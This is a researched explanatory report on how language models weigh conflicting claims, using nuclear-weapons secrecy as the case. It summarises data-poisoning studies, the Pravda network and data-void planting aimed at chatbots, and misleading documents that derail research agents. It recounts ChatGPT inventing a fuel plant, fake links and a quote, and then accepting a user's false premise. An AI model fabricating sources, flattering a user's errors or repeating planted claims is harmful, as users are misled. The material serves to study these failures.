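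Researchers further trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set that invites popular misconceptions, and then tested it on the remaining 164. The questions concern unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality is no help with a question about the climate. The share of truthful answers nevertheless rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%. An automatic judge produced these scores. The researchers' own marking was harsher but showed the same pattern: 32% before training, 58% after training on true answers and 7% after training on false ones.

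The gain was much smaller on a separate set of misconceptions, where truthful answers rose from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The researchers point out that TruthfulQA has superficial patterns a model could exploit, since "no" is often the right answer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a tendency to deny claims. A model with that tendency would correctly reject claims about red mercury, but would also reject surprising claims that are true.

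A second experiment, with arithmetic, shows more clearly when this kind of generalisation works. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sums by invented writers. Every symbol had a right and a wrong meaning, so a writer might correctly use a symbol for addition or mistake it for subtraction. In one version of the data, some writers were right about nearly every symbol and others were wrong about nearly all of them. In the other version, each writer was right about some symbols and wrong about the rest, with little overlap between writers. The model was then given new writers' sums with three symbols and had to continue them with a fourth.

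When the original writers fell into a reliable and an unreliable group, the model continued a reliable newcomer's sums correctly. Without such groups, it had no clear pattern to follow. It gave wrong answers even for the newcomer with the best record, because the known writer most like that newcomer was wrong about the fourth symbol. The training data contained the right meaning of every symbol in both versions, but in the second version the right answers had nothing in common.

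The researchers also applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of the model trained on the first version. They could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer to a sum, whichever kind of writer the model was continuing. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one. If large models do the same with facts, a minority claim can survive pretraining, and post-training may change which claim the model gives without teaching it anything new. That would be encouraging for sorting reliable claims from erroneous ones, but the model would still need a basis for selecting the right one.

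### Planted falsehoods in medicine

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset and trained models on it. Even a small amount of misinformation was enough to produce harmful models, according to the summary by PSNet (2025), a US government website on patient safety.

The dataset was The Pile, a large public collection of text. The supplement by Alber and colleagues shows that most mentions of the medical concepts they counted in it came from two archives of biomedical literature. The planted text did damage even though this general corpus already held a great deal of professional medical writing. A review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, adds that the corrupted models in a data-poisoning study, apparently this one, could still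 do well on common benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks could have missed the problem.

An attacker chooses which false claims to plant, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary mistakes on the web have the same effect. But it makes it unlikely that a model discards a false claim merely because better sources outnumber the bad ones.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Medical experts can build such a database because they can publish what they know. For disputed claims about warheads, the no-comment policy forbids the people who could fill in the database from doing so.

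### How much of this carries over to nuclear weapons

In the nuclear literature, a declassified report, a physics textbook, a newspaper story and a forum post look different even without a domain name, so a model could learn to treat them differently. On many subjects it could also learn which to trust. Textbooks agree with one another about half-lives, and the same corpus contains both outside estimates of the US stockpile and the later official counts that came close to them. A model trained on both has something like the questions and answers from which Pythia learned which string to rely on. The conditions for learning source trust are therefore reasonably good for established physics, released history and exposed hoaxes.

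Training gives a model much less help with technical claims whose truth remains secret. No public text shows whether these claims are correct, so a source's accuracy on them can't affect how well the model predicts anything else. The model can still judge the source by its record on subjects where the answers are public. A historian who gets dates and names right is probably careful in general, and human readers make the same inference. But getting a date right mostly takes a good archive, and an archive with the relevant pages redacted doesn't show how a component worked. On that question, the historian may have copied a plausible guess, as everyone else did.

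It also isn't clear that the reliable writers on nuclear weapons have much in common. Coster-Mullen was a truck driver, and his account of the first atomic bombs won over other researchers. Cohen was a Manhattan Project physicist who believed in red mercury. The flawed plans in Operation Merlin came from a genuine design, so they presumably looked like one. These are only a few cases, and they are famous partly because they are odd. Still, they resemble the version of the arithmetic experiment in which different writers were right about different things, and the model generalised badly in that version.

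Rare claims are also harder for models to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit when each appeared 100 times. They used small models and synthetic text, so their figures don't give a threshold for commercial systems. But the results suggest that a model may learn a claim from three obscure pages too weakly for it to influence answers when a conflicting claim is more common, however good those pages are.

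### How sure the answer sounds

A model that couldn't tell which claim was right would be less misleading if it sounded unsure. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can see how sure it is from the probability it gives each answer. Everyone else has to go by what it writes, such as "about 70%" or "almost certainly", which may not match those probabilities.

A common way to grade confidence is the Brier score. For each claim, the examiner takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the claim and subtracts the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The examiner then squares the difference and averages over all the claims:

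Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A score of zero is perfect, and lower scores are better. Suppose the Valdorian archives open and show that the Heron test took place in 1952. A model that gave 1951 a probability of 97% scores 0.94 on that claim, one that matched the frequencies and gave 70% scores 0.49, and one that allowed for the copying and gave 16% scores 0.03. A single claim is weak evidence because the archives could easily have shown 1951, so examiners average the scores over many claims.

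The score reflects both calibration and how well a model separates true claims from false ones. If half the claims on a list are true, a model that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A model that gives 60% to every true claim and 55% to every false one scores 0.23, which is hardly better, because it can tell the two groups apart but gives them nearly the same probability. If it moved to 95% and 5%, its score would drop to 0.0025.

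The standard example of calibration after pretraining comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though OpenAI has long since replaced the model it describes. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct. Before post-training, the two generally matched. OpenAI commented that post-training "hurts calibration significantly", and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

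On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used, the model did about equally well on average before and after post-training. It became much better at rejecting popular misconceptions, as measured by TruthfulQA, although OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained any of those questions. Post-training also made the model's probabilities less informative.

Good calibration before post-training is less reassuring for nuclear claims than for exam questions. Pretraining matches a model's probabilities to the text. When exam questions have settled answers, most of the relevant text is presumably right, so a model that matches the text also comes close to matching the truth. But forty of forty-three pages give the number of Herons as 120. A model that gave 120 a probability of 93% would match the text, but the user couldn't tell from that probability how much independent evidence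 there is for the number.

Later work suggests that the effect of post-training was not limited to GPT-4. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) examined a version of the open model Llama 3.1 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. The model was significantly overconfident, and further training designed to correct this brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

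*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports tests on five models and seven benchmarks. It argues that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, tends to preserve calibration because it keeps the same kind of objective as pretraining. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns the most reward, and a model can earn more by concentrating its probability on one answer than by spreading it in proportion to the evidence. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average from 0.806 to 0.879. They also propose supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore the lost reliability.

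These results show that overconfidence comes at least partly from training choices, and that developers can reduce it. But supervised fine-tuning needs example answers, and nobody can publish a confirmed answer for a disputed weapons claim. Developers would have to hope that a model trained to be cautious on other subjects is also cautious on this one.

### Why guessing pays

Some of what a model states about nuclear weapons won't come from any source. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

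Their explanation begins with pretraining. A birthday is an arbitrary fact because it can't be predicted from patterns in other facts. For such facts, they prove that a model which matches its training text will state falsehoods at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of the argument. The proof assumes that every training text is true, so errors copied from false texts are additional. Production numbers and test dates are often arbitrary in the same way, and many probably appear in only one book or released memo. A user who gets a wrong number from a model therefore can't tell whether the error was copied from a source or produced by the model.

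A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however low the chance of being right, so a developer who tunes a model to rank well on these tests will tend to produce one that guesses.

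Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that gives partial credit, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight benchmarks with the same fault. All eight are among the nine that Kalai and colleagues had listed two months earlier, so this may not be an independent count.

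Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. The examiner tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and takes off 9 points for a mistake. For a target *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is 70% sure would score an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points by answering, so it does better to abstain. At exactly 90% it would break even. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used milder penalties for the same reason.

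The argument about incentives is persuasive but limited. It rests on a simple proof and a survey of benchmarks rather than on a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence would disappear if the rules changed. Developers can also reward caution in post-training regardless of how public benchmarks are scored.

People who write benchmarks choose questions with known answers, so "I don't know" may be better than a wrong answer but is never the correct one. But if a user asks how an undisclosed nuclear weapon component worked, the correct answer may be that published accounts differ and no official has confirmed any of them. Anyone can check that answer against the public record, so a developer could train a model to give it without knowing any secrets. The model would then be well calibrated about the state of the evidence,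 even though it couldn't tell which claims were true.

### Questions that contain the error

The conflicting claims discussed so far were all in the training text, but users also make claims in their questions. Someone who asks why Valdoria needed as many as 120 Herons is already assuming that figure. The most likely continuation is to explain the need, because people who write about a question mostly accept its premises.

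Joshi and colleagues found signs that a question affects the answer in this way. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using only the model's internal activity before it began to answer. The classifier did better than chance, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers suggest that it was detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it. On their theory, a question that sounds like it came from a misinformed writer leads the model to answer as a misinformed writer would.

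OpenAI admitted in 2023 that GPT-4 could be "overly gullible" about obviously false statements from users. *When Helpfulness Backfires* studied the problem in medicine, using a list of 550 common drugs that pairs each brand name with its generic name. Both names refer to the same drug, so a request that treats them as different drugs is illogical. The models did not reliably resist illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to see what was wrong. A high score on a test of medical facts therefore didn't guarantee that a model would use those facts to correct a user. Newer models may do better, and the paper recommends changes in training that could help.

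A model is probably easier to lead on an unsettled nuclear claim, because it has no firm knowledge on which to base an objection. The drug models could have recalled that both names refer to one drug. A model that gives 120 Herons a probability of 93% has little reason to question a user who mentions 120, and it can also find support for 75 if the user mentions that instead.

When the model agrees with the user's number, that agreement is very weak evidence because both got the number from copies of the same claim. The user took it from one of the forty pages, the model learned it from the others, and all of them go back to the journalist who guessed from the size of the factory. The user may still feel that a second source has confirmed the number. If the user then posts the conversation online, the next model will train on one more copy of the guess.

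## What web search and step-by-step reasoning add

A chatbot that can search the web doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. If the Valdorian archives released the Heron factory's invoices last week, no model has trained on them yet, but a search could find them. A model that reasons step by step before it answers could then work out what 80 sets of tail fins imply about the number of bombs. To do so, it has to find the invoices, read them and give them more weight than the forty pages that put the number at 120.

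### From the question to the search results

A model with web access typically turns the question into search queries, gets a ranked list of pages from a search engine, reads some of them, weighs their evidence, and writes an answer. A false claim can get through at any of these steps.

The user's wording shapes the search query. If someone asks why Valdoria built as many as 120 Herons, the model will probably search for pages with "120" in them. A broader search may bring up the other figure, but not always, and a model that finds only one side of a dispute may not detect it. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected web pages on controversial yes-or-no questions by searching Google for each statement and its opposite, but had to drop 313 questions because the searches hadn't produced a usable page on both sides.

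Search engines tend to favour recent pages that match the query closely, but neither recency nor a close match has much to do with accuracy. The choice of search tool still matters a great deal, although even the best tool can only return pages that exist. *SourceBench* (2026) compared DeepSeek models with different search tools and found that a model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good tool than a reasoning model did with a poorer one.

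According to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models often retrieve relevant pages but answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages. Those answers were more likely to be out of date and to misrepresent the sources they cited. Giving the model the evidence directly reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In some of the remaining cases, the retrieved answer ranked above an outdated answer from training partway through the model's internal processing, but the model still gave the outdated one.

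Relying on snippets is particularly risky with the nuclear literature because authors tend to put their reasoning and doubts in the body of an article. A snippet of the article about an alleged CIA plan for Iraq might contain only the headline.

### Which evidence sways a model

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on how models weigh conflicting web pages. They asked a model a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and gave it one real web paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. They then had another model edit the paragraphs to see which edits changed the win rate.

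Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end of a paragraph, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made the paragraph slightly less likely to win. Relevance had a much larger effect. A paragraph won substantially more often if it opened with a line saying it was about the question, although the line contained no evidence. When the researchers asked the models directly how convincing each paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won.

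The models in this experiment, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now obsolete. The researchers also left out web addresses and dates, so the models had little evidence of who had published a paragraph.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and companies, each attributed to an invented source. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise found that models favour particular sources, and that larger models do so more strongly. So models take into account who published a claim when they can see it. Without that information, they have little basis for telling sources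 apart. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models with plain retrieval treated all documents as equally valid, and that adding information about the publishers improved the results.

But Schuster and colleagues reversed the preference for government sources by repeating the other claim. In one test, a government agency supported one fact and a social media account supported the other. When the researchers included the account's table of facts twice, all the models switched to the account, and the average preference moved by about 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different accounts moved it by 34 points, while naming both accounts above a single copy moved it by only 6. The models therefore responded mainly to the repetition of the text, and hardly at all to the number of sources supporting it.

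Naphade found a similar effect with real web pages. When every document contradicted a model's initial answer, a set of different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. When the answer did change, it took slightly more paraphrases than separate documents. Even so, a model that counted independent sources would have given the paraphrases much less weight. The forty pages about the Heron are essentially paraphrases of one magazine article.

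Both experiments used models that are now fairly old or small, and Schuster and colleagues required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. They also found that, after further training and with an instruction to consider credibility, one small model lost up to 79% of its bias towards repeated text and kept most of its preference for official sources. That preference is useful for facts the government has published, such as the yield of the B-53. There is no official page on a disputed component, so the model has to choose among unofficial ones.

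Research agents are newer systems that search and read over many steps before they write a report. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested them by adding one plausible document that stated a wrong answer outright, while keeping the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same. The agents did not consistently work out the right answer from the records when they could take the wrong one from the document. A model that has found the Heron invoices is in much the same position, because it has to infer the answer to a question about bombs from invoices that don't mention it, while a magazine article can simply state a number.

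Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that one misleading document was usually enough to mislead a research agent, and that further documents added little. Other models consistently classified the material as misleading when asked to check it separately, but agents could still adopt its conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

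Models' internal activity also seems to reflect conflicts that their answers don't mention. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) examined this activity in 16 models between reading a set of documents and answering. A simple classifier using a single layer could reliably tell whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. The models still answered confidently from contradictory documents. According to *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models also fail to lower their confidence when the evidence is unreliable.

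Asking the model which source it relied on doesn't help much. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 which document had affected its answer most, then checked by removing the documents one at a time. The model named the right document for only 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have been right about 11% of the time.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper should be easy to recognize as unreliable, because the journal has publicly withdrawn it and usually explained why. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The journals had withdrawn all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given each paper's title and abstract, the models wrongly classified 82%, 84% and 88% of the papers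 as not retracted.

The models had learned something about retractions, since all three recognised the same 14 retracted papers, where chance would have produced fewer than one. They rarely claimed that a sound paper had been retracted, making this error 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers. But their explanations for real retractions were often wrong. When they missed a retraction, they often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated one, as if those were the only evidence. A 2025 study by Thelwall and others had suggested that models might never consider a retraction when answering a question about the paper's subject.

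A web search could solve much of this problem. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text detected this in eight of nine cases. So a model that opens the journal's current page will probably detect the retraction, but one that finds an archived copy or reads only a snippet may not.

Most errors in the nuclear literature have nothing like a retraction notice attached, partly because of the no-comment policy. A model could search very thoroughly and still find no warning that a page has been wrong for fifty years.

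### The Pravda network and thinly covered topics

Some people publish false claims specifically for chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

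The following month, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18%.

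Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. They put 13 prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claims. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot. Fourteen of these were responses to NewsGuard's highly specific prompts, and the other 20 were responses to similarly narrow prompts that the researchers wrote to match stories on Pravda sites. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no such citations.

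Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the problem was data voids, topics on which a search finds few or no good sources. They argued that if the network had manipulated the models generally, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, withholding the full list, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. The last criticism seems to conflict with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts the two separately. The audits used different mixes of prompts and chatbots, so 33% and 5% don't measure quite the same thing.

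The two explanations are compatible, as an article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues. Someone who plants stories deliberately will have most success where there is little competition. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. Alyukov and colleagues' results are good evidence about where false pages reach an answer, but they don't show why anyone published them.

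In a later experiment, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted the pages themselves, so there was no doubt about their source. They published one page on each of 56 thinly covered topics, then put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their page appeared in 31% of the answers, usually with a citation. One page was enough because the models had little else to use. An answer could use the page without endorsing it, but only 27% of the answers that cited or used it carried a warning. Sceptical questions helped only slightly.

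False pages can also reach models through training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that one European model's developers removed the network's domains from their training data, which they could do because investigators had already identified the sites. Nobody can draw up a similar list for the nuclear literature, since careful authors can make the same mistakes as careless ones.

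Many questions about nuclear weapons are more like the narrow prompts than the prompts about widely debunked claims. A question about one part of an old warhead may match only a handful of pages, and some of those may depend on the others. Few journalists write about such details, so a search finds no mainstream account to compare those pages with. A search for red mercury, by contrast, brings up decades of debunking.

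A nuclear data void can form without anyone planting false claims, because secrecy keeps good sources out and enthusiasts' guesses fill the gap. It is also harder to repair. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids before false stories do, but the people best able to describe a secret component aren't allowed to write about it.

### What a calculation can refute

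Sources that copy one another are hard to weigh, but a model can test some claims without counting sources. It can check whether a claim conflicts with known physics, uses units that make no sense, or contradicts a document the author hadn't seen. Such a conflict counts against the claim just as much however many pages repeat it.

Suppose that forty web pages give the output of a hydroelectric dam in Valdoria as 80 megawatts. The water falls 50 metres, and the turbines can take at most 100 cubic metres a second. A cubic metre of water has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, and each kilogram releases 9.81 joules of energy for every metre it falls. The most power the water can supply is therefore

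1,000 × 9.81 × 100 × 50 ≈ 49,000,000 watts

or 49 megawatts. No turbine can turn this into 80 megawatts, and more copies of the claim would not help it.

Another page gives the output as "40 megawatts a year". That can't be right as written, because a megawatt is already a rate, one million joules a second. The author has probably confused power with energy, though the number 40 may still be right.

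A third page gives the dam's capacity as 30 megawatts, which is physically possible. But according to the electricity ministry's accounts, the dam supplied 300,000 megawatt-hours last year. A 30-megawatt dam running for all 8,760 hours of the year could supply only 262,800 megawatt-hours, so either the page or the accounts must be wrong.

These checks depend on the other figures being correct. The first shows that the height, flow and output can't all be right. If the flow were a misprint and the turbines could really take 200 cubic metres a second, 80 megawatts would be possible. A careful model would report the conflict and look for the source of each figure before deciding which to reject.

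Reasoning has had mixed results when models are asked to use it to decide which documents to believe. Naphade found that prompting models to reason step by step changed the average probability of a "yes" by about half a percentage point or less, though larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* found that explicit reasoning about the retrieved documents reduced the influence of unreliable sources. When the documents contain nothing to calculate or compare, a model that reasons for longer may just write a longer justification for the answer it would have given anyway.

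### Finding errors in scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes SPOT, a test of how well models find real errors in scientific papers. It uses 83 recent papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough to lead to a published correction or a retraction. The models received each paper's text and images and had to say what was wrong and where.

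OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21% of the errors. Of the mistakes it reported, 6% matched a known error, and the researchers counted the rest as false alarms. Some of those could have been real errors, but the researchers thought this highly unlikely after experts examined a sample. Repeated runs on the same paper rarely found the same errors.

The results varied widely by type of error. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated images. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, found 44% of the image errors. The models also had trouble with specialist knowledge that is probably missing from the web and with calculations that the authors hadn't written out in full. Both problems are likely with the nuclear literature.

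Later tests produced higher scores, but they used errors planted for the test. *FLAWS* (2025) had models insert errors into published papers to invalidate a key claim, producing 713 paper-error pairs. GPT-5 did best, finding 39% of the errors when it could list ten suspect passages per paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak also cites a June 2026 study in which the best system found 72% of planted errors across eight subject areas.

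The tests differ in subject and in how the researchers obtained the errors, so the rise from 21% to 71% doesn't measure progress. Litvak's results don't show a clear benefit from more reasoning. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with its reasoning set to high and 66 with it off, while the older GPT-5.4 caught 56 with high reasoning and 60 without. Litvak warns that gaps of a few errors mean little in a test of this size.

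All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed to know. An omission doesn't contradict the surrounding text the way a false statement can, so detecting it requires prior information about what should be there. The flawed plans in Operation Merlin had omissions as well as alterations, and censors have left many gaps in the public record.

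Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could make a tool useless for sorting true claims from false ones. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were justified. Thelwall asked three models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Depending on the model and journal, they answered yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles. A rough manual check of 30 articles found only two in which the alleged error was a plausible flaw of any importance. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that a checker built on GPT-5 detected an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at a leading AI conference, but the significance of that figure depends heavily on how often the checker was right.

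Models became much better at mathematics during 2026, so current ones would probably beat o3's score on SPOT, especially on equations. The gain for other errors may be smaller. o3 found one in five of the errors in SPOT, although it scored above 80% on several difficult science and mathematics tests. A mathematics problem normally states everything needed to solve it, and a correct proof shows that the answer is right, whereas a reader of a historical account has to notice which assumption needs checking and then find evidence about it. If that evidence is a measurement nobody has published, being better at mathematics won't provide it.

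### Possible and true

Two more pages about the Valdorian dam give its output as 40 and 44 megawatts. Both figures are below the limit of 49 and consistent with the ministry's accounts. At least one is wrong, but a model cannot find out which by repeating the calculation, however accurately.

Passing such checks is weaker evidence for a claim the more often false claims pass them too. Suppose that half the claims on some subject are true and that true claims always pass. If only 20% of the false ones pass, the probability that a passing claim is true is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. If 90% of the false ones pass, it is about 53%, only slightly above the 50% before the check.

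The second case is probably closer to the truth for disputed claims about weapons. Careful outsiders check their guesses against known physics and released documents before publishing, so a model that repeats those checks will seldom find a conflict. Forgers who start from a genuine document also keep most of its consistency. Reasoning is likely to work best on careless claims, including garbled units, impossible totals and hoaxes whose descriptions contradict one another.

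A model can also use a convincing calculation to reject a true claim as impossible if it misunderstands a technical convention or relies on an incorrect published value. The experts in Son and colleagues' study found that even the strongest models made mistakes like those of students who had misunderstood the material.

Even a sound demonstration that a design could work would not show that anyone built it. A programme may have rejected a workable design because of its budget, its factories or a dispute between managers. A published account of a weapon could therefore fit all the public evidence and still be false of every weapon any country has made.

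Calculation often cannot test claims about people and programmes. One example is the story that Stimson honeymooned in Kyoto. A newly married couple could have travelled there in 1893, so reasoning from general knowledge would not have exposed the story as false without his letters.

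## What has been measured on nuclear questions

Most experiments on how models handle conflicting claims used medicine, controversial questions or invented people. AI companies and the US government have tested models on nuclear subjects, but mainly to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Those tests don't necessarily show whether a model can tell reliable claims from erroneous ones, because it could be quite helpful by explaining settled physics, without having to choose between two published accounts.

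### An imaginary fuel plant

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, published an early trial of ChatGPT in March 2023. Pan (*ChatGPT*, 2023) asked the chatbot who could make fuel for the VVER, a Russian type of power reactor. It listed several real companies along with "TVEL-Kazakhstan", which supposedly had a plant in the city of Stepnogorsk. The plant did not exist. When Pan asked for a source, ChatGPT gave links to two real organisations' websites, but neither had published the pages. When told that a link didn't work, it produced new ones and a quotation from the company's director, and later added that the plant could make 120 tons of fuel a year.

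Pan then objected that Stepnogorsk had no fuel plant. ChatGPT apologised and said the plant was in Ust-Kamenogorsk, where Kazakhstan's real one is. Pan next claimed, falsely, that the country had two plants. ChatGPT agreed and described a second one in Stepnogorsk. When Pan revealed that this had been a test, ChatGPT agreed that there was only one.

ChatGPT accepted a true claim and a false one about equally readily, so it failed to tell them apart, at least when the claims came from the user. But this was one conversation with a long-obsolete model, and ChatGPT had apparently invented the plant itself rather than repeating an error from the literature. Pan also found that ChatGPT got a surprising number of facts right about arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia, but Pan gave no count. Pan could catch the mistakes only because the number of civilian fuel plants in Kazakhstan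 is public.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

The most detailed published tests on nuclear questions are the three in the system card that OpenAI (2024) released in December 2024 for o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

In the first test, nine specialists with backgrounds in industry and government tried to get help with developing nuclear or radiological weapons from a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. Before starting, they learned OpenAI's four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and took a 20-question quiz on them. Of their 42 conversations, 32 had a final rating of low and 10 of medium. The released version of o1 refused the prompts that had led to medium or high ratings, and OpenAI rated its overall nuclear risk as low.

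On review, other experts lowered the ratings of four conversations, nearly one in ten, that had first been rated high. OpenAI sent only ratings of high or above for this review, so it would not have caught any conversation wrongly rated below high.

These ratings concern how much a conversation could help, which may have little to do with whether the model can tell reliable claims from erroneous ones. A model might get a medium rating for explaining textbook material well, or a low one for being vague. The experts would presumably have noticed a mistake in basic physics, but on a disputed claim, an expert without access to classified information could only have compared the answer with the same literature the model had learned from. If any of the nine held clearances, the no-comment policy would have forbidden them to tell OpenAI which disputed claims were right. Even a high rating might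 have counted as a comment if the expert gave it because a secret detail was accurate.

The other two tests were multiple-choice exams written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering and weapons physics, with an emphasis on topics that matter for preventing the spread of weapons, such as detection, enrichment and reactor physics. The released version of o1 beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 20%. The second exam had 87 harder questions, which required calculations, connections between fields and tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that people seldom write down. On this exam, o1 scored 70%. OpenAI compared its models' biology scores with those of PhD scientists but gave no human score for either nuclear exam, so it is hard to judge how good 70% is.

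OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data in these tests. It said that this limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help. Within the limits of its testing, OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully assist in developing nuclear weapons.

OpenAI said it had filtered sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its training data. The results therefore do not show whether a poor answer from o1 came from misjudging the published claims or from never having seen them.

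### Why an exam score can't show sorting

Suppose that an exam has 100 questions. For 90 of them, the most common published answer is correct, and for the other 10 it is a much-copied mistake. One imaginary model, the Repeater, always gives the most common published answer. Another, the Sorter, always gives the true one. Their scores depend on where the examiner got the answer key:

| Answer key | Repeater | Sorter |
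|---|---|---|
| Most common published answer, all 100 questions | 100% | 90% |
| True answer, all 100 questions | 90% | 100% |
| True answer, only the 90 settled questions | 100% | 100% |

Only the second key gives the better model the better score, and an examiner can write it only by knowing the truth about the ten disputed claims. An examiner who takes every answer from the literature writes the first key, which penalises the Sorter for being right. For example, if the examiner asked how many Herons Valdoria built and took the answer from the forty pages, a model would lose a point for correctly answering 75. A careful examiner who drops all the doubtful questions writes the third key, which can't distinguish the two models.

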